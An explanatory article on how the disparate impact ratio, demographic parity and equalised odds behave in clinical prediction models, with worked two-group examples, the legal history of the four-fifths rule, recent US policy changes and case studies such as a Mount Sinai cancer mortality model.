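# The disparate impact ratio and other group-parity metrics in health data: what they measure and where they mislead

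## What the disparate impact ratio and the other parity metrics measure

The disparate impact ratio is the rate of positive results in a group that analysts suspect is at a disadvantage, divided by the rate in a comparison group. A value of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0.5 means the first group gets positive results half as often. Regulators in the United States used the ratio to look for discrimination in hiring. Computer scientists later adopted it to audit software that makes decisions about people, and it now appears in studies of medical prediction models, usually alongside two other fairness tests, demographic parity and equalised odds.

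Each of these parity metrics is calculated by finding a rate for each group and comparing the results. The metrics differ only in which rate they use, but a model can satisfy one exactly and fail another badly on the same patients.

### Predictions, thresholds and the four counts

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now, or will develop one within some period. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before an operation how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. An operation is either performed or not, so someone has to choose a decision threshold. Patients whose estimated risk reaches the threshold count as positive and become candidates for more extensive surgery.

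The usual recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5 per cent (nineteen unneeded operations for each needed one) to 40 per cent (three for every two). Choosing the threshold is therefore a medical judgement about which mistakes matter more, and every metric that uses yes-or-no predictions depends on that choice.

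Once the outcomes are known, each patient belongs in one cell of a two-by-two table. True positives (TP) are ill patients the model flagged, and false negatives (FN) are ill patients it did not flag. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it did not flag. The basic rates all come from these four counts.

| Rate | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
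| Base rate, or prevalence | Share of the group that has the outcome | (TP + FN) / everyone |
| Positive prediction rate | Share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / everyone |
| True positive rate, or sensitivity | Share of ill patients whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| False positive rate | Share of healthy patients whom the model flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) |

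The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both have true positives in the numerator. The true positive rate matters to a patient who is ill, because it is the chance that the model flags them. Once a patient has a positive result, they need the positive predictive value, which is the chance that they are ill.

Calibration is a property of a model's predicted probabilities, before anyone applies a threshold. A model is well calibrated if about 10 per cent of the patients it gives a 10 per cent risk have the outcome, and likewise at every other level of risk. Let Y be the recorded outcome (1 if ill, 0 if not), S the model's risk estimate and G the group. Calibration within groups means that P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every risk estimate s and every group g, where the bar means "given that".

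A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery. A model can also be miscalibrated in only one group, or in opposite directions in different groups. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) cites the Framingham Offspring Risk Score for type 2 diabetes, which tended to underestimate risk in Black people and overestimate it in White people.

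### The label ratio and the prediction ratio

"Positive" can refer to a recorded illness or to a model's flag, so there are two disparate impact ratios. With Ŷ for the model's yes-or-no prediction, B for the group at a suspected disadvantage and A for the comparison group, they are:

Label ratio = P(Y = 1 | G = B) / P(Y = 1 | G = A)

Prediction ratio = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A)

The label ratio is one group's base rate divided by another's. It describes the data and doesn't depend on any model. The prediction ratio describes a particular model's predictions at a particular threshold.

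The literature often uses the same name for the ratio in recorded data and the ratio in a classifier's output. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) define disparate impact on the classes recorded in a data set, then apply the same ratio to a classifier's output. This does little harm in their example, where the recorded class is "will hire". That record is itself a decision, so a low ratio in the records is already what a court might worry about. Medical records differ because they usually record an illness, which is not a decision anyone made.

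*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes an open-source toolkit that computes disparate impact both on a data set, as the ratio of base rates, and on a classifier's predicted labels. Because the toolkit stores recorded outcomes and predictions in the same kind of object, a user could easily compute one ratio and report it as the other by mistake.

A label ratio of 0.5 also has more than one possible explanation. Group B may have half as much of the illness, or doctors may have diagnosed a smaller share of its cases. Paulus and Kent (2020) note in *Predictably unequal* that recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are too high in affluent communities compared with underserved ones, because doctors find more of these cancers when they look harder. In that case, a recorded diagnosis is a proxy label, a stand-in for the health state of interest, and the label ratio reflects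 differences in both illness and medical attention.

Papers also differ in which group's rate they use as the numerator. Feldman and colleagues divide the minority's rate by the majority's. *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, a study of emergency departments, divides the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, which turns a ratio of 0.71 into 1.41. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, describes a variant called the p-rule, which computes the ratio both ways and keeps the smaller number. This removes the ambiguity but doesn't show which group has the lower rate.

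Whether a ratio counts as fair can depend on which group is the numerator. KenSci's *Healthcare-specific tools for bias analysis*, a reference page for people who audit health models, gives the fair range as 0.8 to 1.2. A ratio of 1.22 fails this test, but swapping the groups turns it into 0.82, which passes. Health studies that use 0.80 to 1.25 avoid this problem because 1.25 is the reciprocal of 0.80.

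### Demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity

Demographic parity makes the same comparison as the prediction ratio and adds a target. Every group should receive positive predictions at the same rate, whatever its outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, and Paulus and Kent list "disparate impact" as a third name. Analysts can express a departure from parity as a ratio or as a difference. The 2022 survey repeats a warning, with some reason, that ratios are harder to interpret: flag rates of 1 and 2 per cent give the same ratio as flag rates of 40 and 80 per cent, though the gaps are 1 and 40 percentage points. Analysts who use the ratio usually tolerate some departure from parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a convention from US employment practice, only a ratio below 0.80 signals possible discrimination.

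Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections to demographic parity that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised. An institution can satisfy parity by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will when the model had little training data on one of the groups. Parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. If a disease is twice as common in group A as in group B, a model that flags exactly the people who have it will flag twice the percentage of people in A.

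Unequal base rates are normal in medicine. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men, and cites such differences as the reason health studies seldom use parity metrics.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds instead. It lets predictions differ between groups, but only in so far as outcomes differ:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

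Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0) across groups. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates. The name makes most sense in lending, its original setting, where Y = 1 marks a borrower who would repay, and such borrowers should have the same chance of a loan in every group. Medical studies use the same formula, but Y = 1 usually marks an illness, so equal opportunity means that the model finds the same share of ill patients in each group.

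A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, but so does a useless model that flags everybody, because its true and false positive rates are both 1 in every group. Such a model also satisfies demographic parity, so none of these metrics can replace a check of how well the model predicts.

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) call equalised odds inadvisable as a single metric for clinical models, because it is unclear how to combine the two error rates. They would accept reporting the two rates side by side, with caution. That seems right, because a gap in missed illness and a gap in false alarms have different consequences, and a combined number doesn't show which gap a model has.

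### Which metrics need outcome labels

The prediction ratio and demographic parity require only the predictions and each patient's group, so an auditor can compute them in the week a model goes into use, years before anyone knows who developed the disease. The label ratio uses recorded outcomes instead of predictions. The other metrics here (true and false positive rates, positive predictive value, calibration, equalised odds and equal opportunity) require both predictions and outcomes.

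Matos and colleagues sorted 63 fairness metrics by whether they use outcome labels and found that 48 do and 15 do not. They consider metrics that use outcome labels justified when the recorded outcomes are an acceptable picture of the population. When the records reflect inequities that a model should not repeat, such as unequal access to care, they recommend metrics that do not use these labels.

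This advice is hard to apply because of their own conditions for using the disparate impact ratio. They would use it with caution, and only if the rate of positive predictions matters in its own right, the threshold is appropriate, and risk does not differ between the groups. But an analyst needs trustworthy outcomes to establish that risk does not differ, and the lack of such outcomes was the reason for using the ratio. Outside evidence, such as a population survey, might establish this, but the predictions alone cannot.

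### Two groups of a thousand patients

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In group A, 200 patients are ill, and in group B, 100 are, so the label ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. One model, the equal-errors model, has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups. Another, the equal-flags model, flags 170 patients in each group.

| | Equal-errors model, A | Equal-errors model, B | Equal-flags model, A | Equal-flags model, B |
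|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 80 | 120 | 90 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| All patients flagged | 240 | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Ill patients missed | 40 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The equal-errors model satisfies equalised odds exactly, because ill patients have the same chance of being flagged in either group, and so do healthy patients. Yet its prediction ratio is 0.17 / 0.24 = 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio is below 1 only because illness is less common in group B.

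A perfect model would do worse on this test, flagging 200 patients in A and 100 in B for a ratio of 0.50. The equal-errors model reaches 0.71 because B has more healthy patients and therefore more false positives. Doubling the false positive rate to 0.2 in both groups would raise the ratio to 0.81, enough to pass.

The equal-flags model has a prediction ratio of exactly 1.0. It also misses 80 of the 200 ill patients in A and only 10 of the 100 in B, so an ill patient in A is four times as likely to be missed. An auditor who had only the flags would see 170 in each group and find nothing wrong. Swapping the groups would not help, since the ratio would still be 1.0. This is a medical example of the first of the two objections that Hardt and colleagues repeat, which is that selection can be careful in one group and careless in the other even when the same percentage of each is selected.

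Net benefit gives a rough price for the exchange. It counts true positives and subtracts false positives, after weighting the false positives by the odds at the decision threshold:

Net benefit = true positive rate × base rate − false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × w

At a threshold of 10 per cent, w is 1/9, so nine false positives count as much as one true positive, the same trade-off that ADNEX users accept. Per 1,000 patients, the equal-errors model then has a net benefit equivalent to 151 true positives in group A and 70 in group B. The equal-flags model has 114 and 81. Switching from the equal-errors model to the equal-flags model would therefore lower net benefit in group A by the equivalent of 37 true positives and raise it in group B by 11. Net benefit should be compared between models within a group because, as Matos and colleagues note, it is lower where there is less illness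 to find. The gap between 151 and 70 is therefore not by itself a sign of unfairness.

Equal error rates do not give a flag the same meaning in both groups when base rates differ, so we cannot conclude that equalised odds is the right test and the ratio the wrong one. In the equal-errors model, a flagged person has a two-in-three chance of being ill in A but slightly less than an even chance in B. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives this chance, the positive predictive value, as the true positive rate times the base rate, divided by the positive prediction rate. That is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67 for A and 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47 for B.

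Paulus and Kent give a similar example, in which 20 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second are ill. A test that correctly classifies 80 per cent of ill people and 80 per cent of healthy people has a positive predictive value of 50 per cent in the first group and about 63 per cent in the second. For positive and negative results to mean the same in both groups, the false positive rate in the second group would have to rise from 20 to about 39 per cent.

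Garg and colleagues show that a model can have both equal flag rates and equal positive predictive values only if its true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. In the example, such a model would flag only half as large a share of the ill in A as in B, which is even worse for A than the equal-flags model.

### When a positive prediction is a benefit and when it is a burden

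We have not yet established whether being flagged is good for a patient. The metrics come from settings where it was obvious which outcome was better for the recipient. Bellamy and colleagues define a "favorable label" as one that gives the recipient an advantage, such as a loan or a job, and users of their toolkit have to specify which label that is. KenSci's reference page describes any ratio below 1 as favouring the privileged group, regardless of what the label is. That is correct for job offers, but for a model that predicts disease, it depends on what the clinic does with the prediction.

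Paulus and Kent classify medical predictions by whether patients want a particular score. In "positively polar" predictions, patients want a high score because it brings a scarce good, such as a donor organ or a place in a disease management programme. In "negatively polar" predictions, they want a low score because a high one brings something coercive, such as quarantine or involuntary commitment. Many predictions are neither, such as when a patient and a doctor are deciding whether a statin is worth taking and both want an accurate risk estimate. Paulus and Kent argue that these cases raise concerns about bias in the model but not about fairness between groups.

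The equal-errors model has a ratio of 0.71. If a flag leads to a place in a care programme, patients in B get fewer places per head. If it leads to quarantine, they bear less of the burden. If it leads to an invasive test, the ratio combines benefit and burden, because 80 of the 170 patients flagged in B have an illness that the test may catch in time and the other 90 undergo it unnecessarily.

Which error rate matters more also depends on what the flag leads to. *Aequitas* (2018), which describes another audit toolkit, separates assistive interventions, where the harm lies in missing people who need help, from punitive ones, where it lies in flagging people wrongly. The equal-flags model has a prediction ratio of 1.0 in either case, but the group that is worse off changes. If the flag brings help, it is group A, because the model misses 40 per cent of its ill patients, compared with 10 per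 cent in B. If the flag brings a penalty, it is group B, because the model wrongly flags 9 per cent of its healthy members, compared with 6 per cent in A.

One model may serve both purposes. Doctors use equations that estimate kidney function to set drug doses, where everyone involved wants accuracy, and to decide who joins the transplant list, where a patient benefits from a particular result. We can't tell which group is favored by a ratio computed on such an equation without knowing which decision the equation informs.

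## How an 80 per cent hiring rule came to be applied to health models

The ratio's legal history begins with a dispute over access to better-paid jobs. In the 1950s the Duke Power company restricted Black workers at its Dan River power station in North Carolina to the Labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the other departments. It added two aptitude tests in July 1965, on the day the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect.

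The new requirements applied to everyone, but 34 per cent of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 18 per cent of Black men, a ratio of 0.53. On tests of this kind with similar pass marks, 58 per cent of white people and 6 per cent of Black people passed, a ratio of 0.10.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these requirements violated Title VII, the part of the act that covers employment, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance, and employees who met neither requirement were doing their jobs satisfactorily. The company could have kept the requirements, despite the unequal pass rates, if it had shown that they were related to the work.

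### A screen that opened an inquiry

The Court didn't specify how unequal the rates had to be. The 80 per cent figure came from a panel of 32 professionals who advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission, and the state published it in 1972. Four federal agencies then adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. If an employer hires 50 per cent of the men who apply and 20 per cent of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.40. This is below 0.80, so the employer may have to justify its methods.

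Congress wrote the procedure for such disputes into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines, describes three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes unequal results. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice that produces less unequal results and that the employer refuses to adopt.

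The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step, and it wasn't decisive even there. Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.80 could still count against an employer if the difference was statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 might not count if it was based on small numbers. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case that relied on the racial make-up of an Alaskan salmon cannery's workforce. It reasoned that liability based on raw statistics would leave many employers with no practical option except quotas, and it required complainants to identify the specific practice at fault.

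### From inquiry to pass mark

Feldman and colleagues turned the rule into a formula, under which a data set has disparate impact if the ratio is 0.8 or lower. This is a reasonable simplification for a computer scientist, since software can divide one rate by another but can't establish whether a practice is necessary. It also changed the term's meaning, because courts found disparate impact liability only after a dispute about evidence, whereas the formula requires only two rates.

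Health software adopted the formula and its threshold. KenSci's package for auditing health models, fairMLHealth, counts values from 0.8 to 1.2 as "fair" for both the disparate impact ratio and a ratio version of equalised odds. For differences between rates, the fair range is −0.1 to 0.1. The documentation warns that demographic parity may fail when true rates justifiably differ between groups, but the warning is in a table of definitions, away from the ranges.

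PyHealth, an open-source Python library for building health models, computes the disparate impact ratio and the corresponding difference by default. It does not print a range of values considered fair. Its fairness function takes the recorded outcomes as an input, but neither metric uses them. The function also defaults to a probability threshold of 0.5 and treats label 1 as the favourable result. Both defaults can be wrong in a clinic. Surgeons who follow the usual advice use a 10 per cent threshold for ADNEX, so an audit at 0.5 would examine a decision they do not make. Label 1 in medical data usually marks a disease, which is not a favourable result.

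Using 0.80 as a pass mark removes the second and third steps of the legal procedure. In an inquiry, the developer of the equal-errors model, with its ratio of 0.71, could answer that illness is less common in group B. A sceptic could then ask whether doctors had missed some of the illness in B. With a pass mark, nobody needs to have this argument. The equal-flags model would pass without questions, and the developer of the equal-errors model may simply adjust the thresholds until its ratio reaches 0.80.

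The third step is arguably the one most worth keeping in medicine. If two models find illness equally well but one makes its mistakes more evenly across groups, a hospital should prefer that one, whether both models' ratios are above 0.80 or both are below it. This comparison doesn't need a threshold. The history supports the remark in a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture the law.

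### The legal position in late 2026

The US government has been abandoning the rule in employment while health researchers continue to use it. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to stop pursuing disparate impact cases and to remove the theory from their regulations. The Justice Department quotes the order's complaint that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the 1991 text of Title VII remains in force. In December 2025 the department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, on the grounds that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination.

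On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office argues mainly that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself illegal discrimination. Under the opinion, agencies would presume that tests and background checks are related to the job, and complainants would have to prove both what caused a disparity and that a better alternative exists.

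Former leaders of the agencies dispute this reading. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they object that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and that it ignores how the majority in *Ricci* dealt with the supposed conflict. Courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers that liability for disparate impact will not disappear with the Guidelines.

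The argument about incentives also applies to prediction models, whatever its merits as constitutional law. The easiest way to raise a low prediction ratio is to set a different threshold for each group, but then two patients with the same estimated risk may receive different care because they belong to different groups.

The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has proposed rescinding the Guidelines themselves, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that a final rule was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but none appears to have been issued by early December.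 The commission says a rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

Health care has its own law, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and clinical algorithms. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises the duty as taking steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using such tools. A hospital could use a parity metric as one of those steps, but the rule does not require the metric to reach a particular value.

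In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them and that the other provisions remain in force (HHS, 2026). The duty on decision support tools therefore appears to still apply to race, age, disability and the other listed grounds. But a federal case based only on a low ratio looks unlikely for now, given the Justice Department's view of Title VI.

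### Ratios, differences and rare events

The 80 per cent threshold also has problems unrelated to the law, including one that appears when the event being measured is rare. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) tested eight AI models that answer questions about images. They showed the models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked, for example, whether the person was sick or needed immediate attention. A face alone can't settle such questions, so the right answer was usually "cannot tell". The researchers counted answers such as "sick" as adverse and compared their rates between groups.

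On the health questions, the model InternVL3 gave adverse answers for 0.9 per cent of Black faces and 0.1 per cent of Asian faces, a gap of 0.8 percentage points but a ratio of 9. Llama 3.2 gave adverse answers for 58.0 per cent of men and 46.2 per cent of women, a gap of 11.8 points and a ratio of about 1.3. InternVL3 has the larger disparity by ratio and Llama 3.2 has the larger by difference, so Khazaie and colleagues report both measures.

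Applying fairMLHealth's two ranges to these rates and to three invented pairs shows how often the verdicts conflict.

| Case | First rate | Second rate | Ratio | Within 0.8 to 1.2? | Difference | Within −10 to 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, Black and Asian faces | 0.9% | 0.1% | 9.0 | No | +0.8 points | Yes |
| Llama 3.2, men and women | 58.0% | 46.2% | 1.26 | No | +11.8 points | No |
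| Invented, common event | 50% | 62% | 0.81 | Yes | −12 points | No |
| Invented, rare event | 1% | 2% | 0.50 | No | −1 point | Yes |
| The same rare event, relabelled | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | Yes | +1 point | Yes |

For a hospital, the difference between the rates is closer to a count of patients, with 8 more people per 1,000 in one case and 118 more in the other. The ratio is better at revealing that a rare harm falls mostly on one group, which matters if the harm is a death. But when both rates are small, a single answer can change the ratio a lot. InternVL3 answered six scored health questions about each of 171 Asian faces, or 1,026 in all, so a rate of 0.1 per cent represents about one adverse answer. A second adverse answer would have cut the ratio from 9 to between 4 and 5. Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

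The ratio is undefined if nobody in the comparison group gets the positive result. PyHealth then stops with an error, but a user can set it to replace the zero rate with 0.00000001. A rate of 1 per cent in the other group would then give a disparate impact ratio of one million.

### What happens when the label is reversed

Suppose 1 per cent of patients in group B and 2 per cent in group A die in hospital. The ratio of group B's death rate to group A's is 0.50, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the analyst codes survival as the positive label instead, the rates are 99 and 98 per cent and the ratio is 1.01, which passes, although the patients and their outcomes are the same. The difference between the rates only changes sign, from −1 to +1 percentage point.

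With event rates p(B) and p(A), reversing the label changes the ratio from p(B) / p(A) to (1 − p(B)) / (1 − p(A)). When the event is rare in both groups, the second ratio is close to 1, so the test on the favourable label has almost no power to detect a disparity. If 2 per cent of patients in A die, the survival ratio falls below 0.80 only when more than 21.6 per cent of patients in B die. A death rate of 20 per cent in B, ten times the rate in A, would pass with a ratio of 0.82.

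Employment law avoided this problem because the Guidelines always compare the rates at which employers select people. Coding the harmful result as positive does not fix the one-sided version of the rule either. In the InternVL3 example, Black faces are the disadvantaged group, but their ratio is 9.0, so a test that flags only ratios below 0.80 would pass the model.

### Small samples

Hwang, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Equitable Machine Learning Prediction of Ankle Reinjury*, followed 96 physically active people with chronically unstable ankles for two years. In that time, 28 of the 49 men and 13 of the 47 women sprained the ankle again. With one decision threshold for everyone, the main model's ratio of predicted reinjury rates, women to men, was 0.428 (95 per cent interval 0.252 to 0.626). With a separate threshold for each sex, the ratio rose to 0.683 (0.435 to 1.000).

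The first interval is entirely below 0.80, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the low ratio. A better explanation is that the women had fewer injuries. The label ratio is (13/47) / (28/49), or about 0.48, so a perfect model would also have fallen below 0.80. The separate thresholds moved the ratio further from 0.48. Hwang and colleagues nevertheless treat the remaining distance from 0.80 as a limitation and call for further work towards full parity. Full parity is the wrong target if the purpose is to find the people who will be injured again.

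The single threshold did have a fault, in that error rates differed between women and men. The model missed 5 of the 13 women who were injured again but only 2 of the 28 men, and it wrongly flagged 13 of the 21 uninjured men but only 8 of the 34 uninjured women. These counts follow from the error rates that Hwang and colleagues report. The larger of the two gaps in error rates was 0.384, and separate thresholds reduced it to 0.164. An auditor who saw only the ratio of 0.428 couldn't tell how much of it came from these errors and how much from the difference in injury rates.

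The second interval, from 0.435 to 1.000, is compatible with both a serious shortfall and exact parity. Two other algorithms, trained on the same people and adjusted in the same way, had ratios of 0.791, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule, and 1.001, which passes, so whether a model passes depends on which algorithm the researchers chose.

The study of 96 people was small, but sampling error matters in larger ones too. If a model truly flags 10 per cent of patients in both groups and an auditor tests it on 100 patients from each, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about three times in ten. With 1,000 patients from each, it will do so about one time in twenty. An auditor who compares several groups, or repeats the audit every month, should expect some false alarms. PyHealth's documentation illustrates its function with only five patients. Two of three are flagged in one group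 and one of two in the other, for a ratio of 1.33. With one fewer flag in the first group, the ratio would be 0.67.

### How often researchers report these metrics

Researchers have often published prominent clinical models without any fairness metric. For *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched in November 2023 for highly cited papers in high-impact journals and found 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None of the 45 evaluated a fairness metric. The researchers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, because they were written after fairness metrics had become an established subject.

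The review covers only two diseases and favours papers old enough to have collected citations, so it can't show how common audits are in 2026. Rountree and colleagues did find it "somewhat common" for papers to compare a model's performance between groups, for example by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it.

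Comparing AUCs is useful, but it can miss the errors that patients experience. In the ankle study, the main model's AUC was nearly the same for women (0.775) and men (0.767), but at the single threshold it identified 93 per cent of the men who were injured again and 62 per cent of the women who were.

A fuller audit by race would have been difficult for many of the 45 studies. Of the 23 cardiovascular papers, 14 had data on race or ethnicity, and in 13 of those more than half the participants came from one group. In one study of over nine million patient records, more than 85 per cent of patients were white or had no recorded ethnicity. Rountree and colleagues add that researchers who report fairness metrics rarely give an interval, so readers often can't tell whether a ratio of 0.75 reflects a disparity or a small sample.

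## A cancer mortality model that met the 80 per cent threshold

The Mount Sinai Health System in New York wanted its oncologists to talk earlier with patients near the end of life about the care they would want. Doctors often overestimate how long such patients will live, and most cancer patients from minority groups die without a documented conversation of this kind. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, describe a model that would prompt these conversations by predicting whether a patient will die within 180 days. They audited the model for racial bias before any clinical use, and it passed.

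The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its 35 variables come from patients' records and do not include race. The most influential are the level of albumin (a blood protein) and the number of hospital admissions.

Clinical leaders at Mount Sinai decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias, whether it compared true positive rates, false positive rates or the rates at which the model flagged patients. The model was cleared on this basis, which gave the four-fifths rule more weight than it had in employment law, where a ratio above 0.80 did not clear an employer.

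### Results by race

The test set contained 43,274 patients, of whom 4,798 (11.1 per cent) died. The last column of this table is calculated from the published counts and error rates.

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4,112 | 373 | 9.1% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 33.6% |
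| Black | 8,180 | 1,209 | 14.8% | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 37.9% |
| White | 22,580 | 2,268 | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 32.2% |
| Other or unknown | 8,301 | 936 | 11.3% | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 32.8% |

Ganta and colleagues left out Native American patients, who numbered fewer than 50. The other four groups make six pairs, and every pair passed on all three metrics. The AUC ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77.

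For Black and White patients, the published disparate impact ratio is 0.86, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.82 to 0.89. The row is labelled "Black compared with White", but the figure is the White rate divided by the Black rate, so the model flagged Black patients more often than White patients. Dividing the Black rate by the White rate gives about 1.16, or 1.18 using the rounded rates in the table above. Because the accepted range of 0.80 to 1.25 is two-sided, the model meets the threshold whichever way the ratio is calculated.

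Ganta and colleagues also tried a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11. The disparate impact ratio fell outside it for Black patients compared with White patients and with the "other or unknown" group.

They still doubted the ratio, writing that disparate impact "may not be a practical target" for clinical data because differences in flag rates may reflect real problems in the health system, such as unequal access to care, that leave some groups at higher risk of death. They describe fairness metrics as descriptive tools for the people running a service, not as mandates. But they also conclude that the ratios suggest the model is fair. This is hard to reconcile with their doubts, because if unequal death rates make a failed ratio hard to interpret, they do the same to a passed one.

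### How base rates and error rates determine the ratio

Every flagged patient either has the outcome or does not, so the share of a group that a model flags is the sum of two parts:

Flagged rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For Black patients at Mount Sinai, this is 0.148 × 0.72 + 0.852 × 0.32 = 0.379. For White patients, it is 0.100 × 0.70 + 0.900 × 0.28 = 0.322. Dividing the first by the second gives the prediction ratio of 1.18.

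Now let a model satisfy equalised odds exactly, with the same true positive rate T and false positive rate F in both groups. If p is a group's base rate, the identity becomes:

Flagged rate = F + p × (T − F)

In other words, the model flags a share F of everybody, whatever their outcome, and an additional share T − F of the people who have the outcome. The blanket part is the same size in both groups, so on its own it would give a ratio of 1. The additional part is proportional to the base rate, so on its own it would give the label ratio. The prediction ratio is a weighted average of the two:

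Prediction ratio = 1 + k × (label ratio − 1), where k = p(A) × (T − F) / (F + p(A) × (T − F))

Here p(A) is the base rate in the comparison group, and k is the additional part's share of that group's flags. If the model flags people with the outcome at a rate at least as high as people without it, k is between 0 and 1, so the prediction ratio lies between 1 and the label ratio. It equals 1 only if the base rates are equal or T = F, which makes the model uninformative. If the base rates differ, it equals the label ratio only when there are no false positives.

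The equal-errors model described earlier fits this pattern, since its prediction ratio of 0.71 lies between 1 and its label ratio of 0.50.

The formula also shows when demographic parity and equalised odds can hold together. Garg and colleagues subtracted one group's flagged rate from the other's and found that the gap equals (T − F) times the gap in base rates, so it is zero only when T equals F or the base rates are equal. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) credits Barocas and colleagues with a version for risk scores, in which both criteria can hold only if base rates are equal or the score carries no information about the outcome.

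Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)Compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show the same result on a graph with the false positive rate on one axis and the true positive rate on the other. For a given base rate, all the pairs of rates at which a model flags, say, 30 per cent of a group lie on a straight line. A group with a different base rate has a line with a different slope, and the two lines cross only where both rates are 0.30. A model at that point does no better than choosing people at random.

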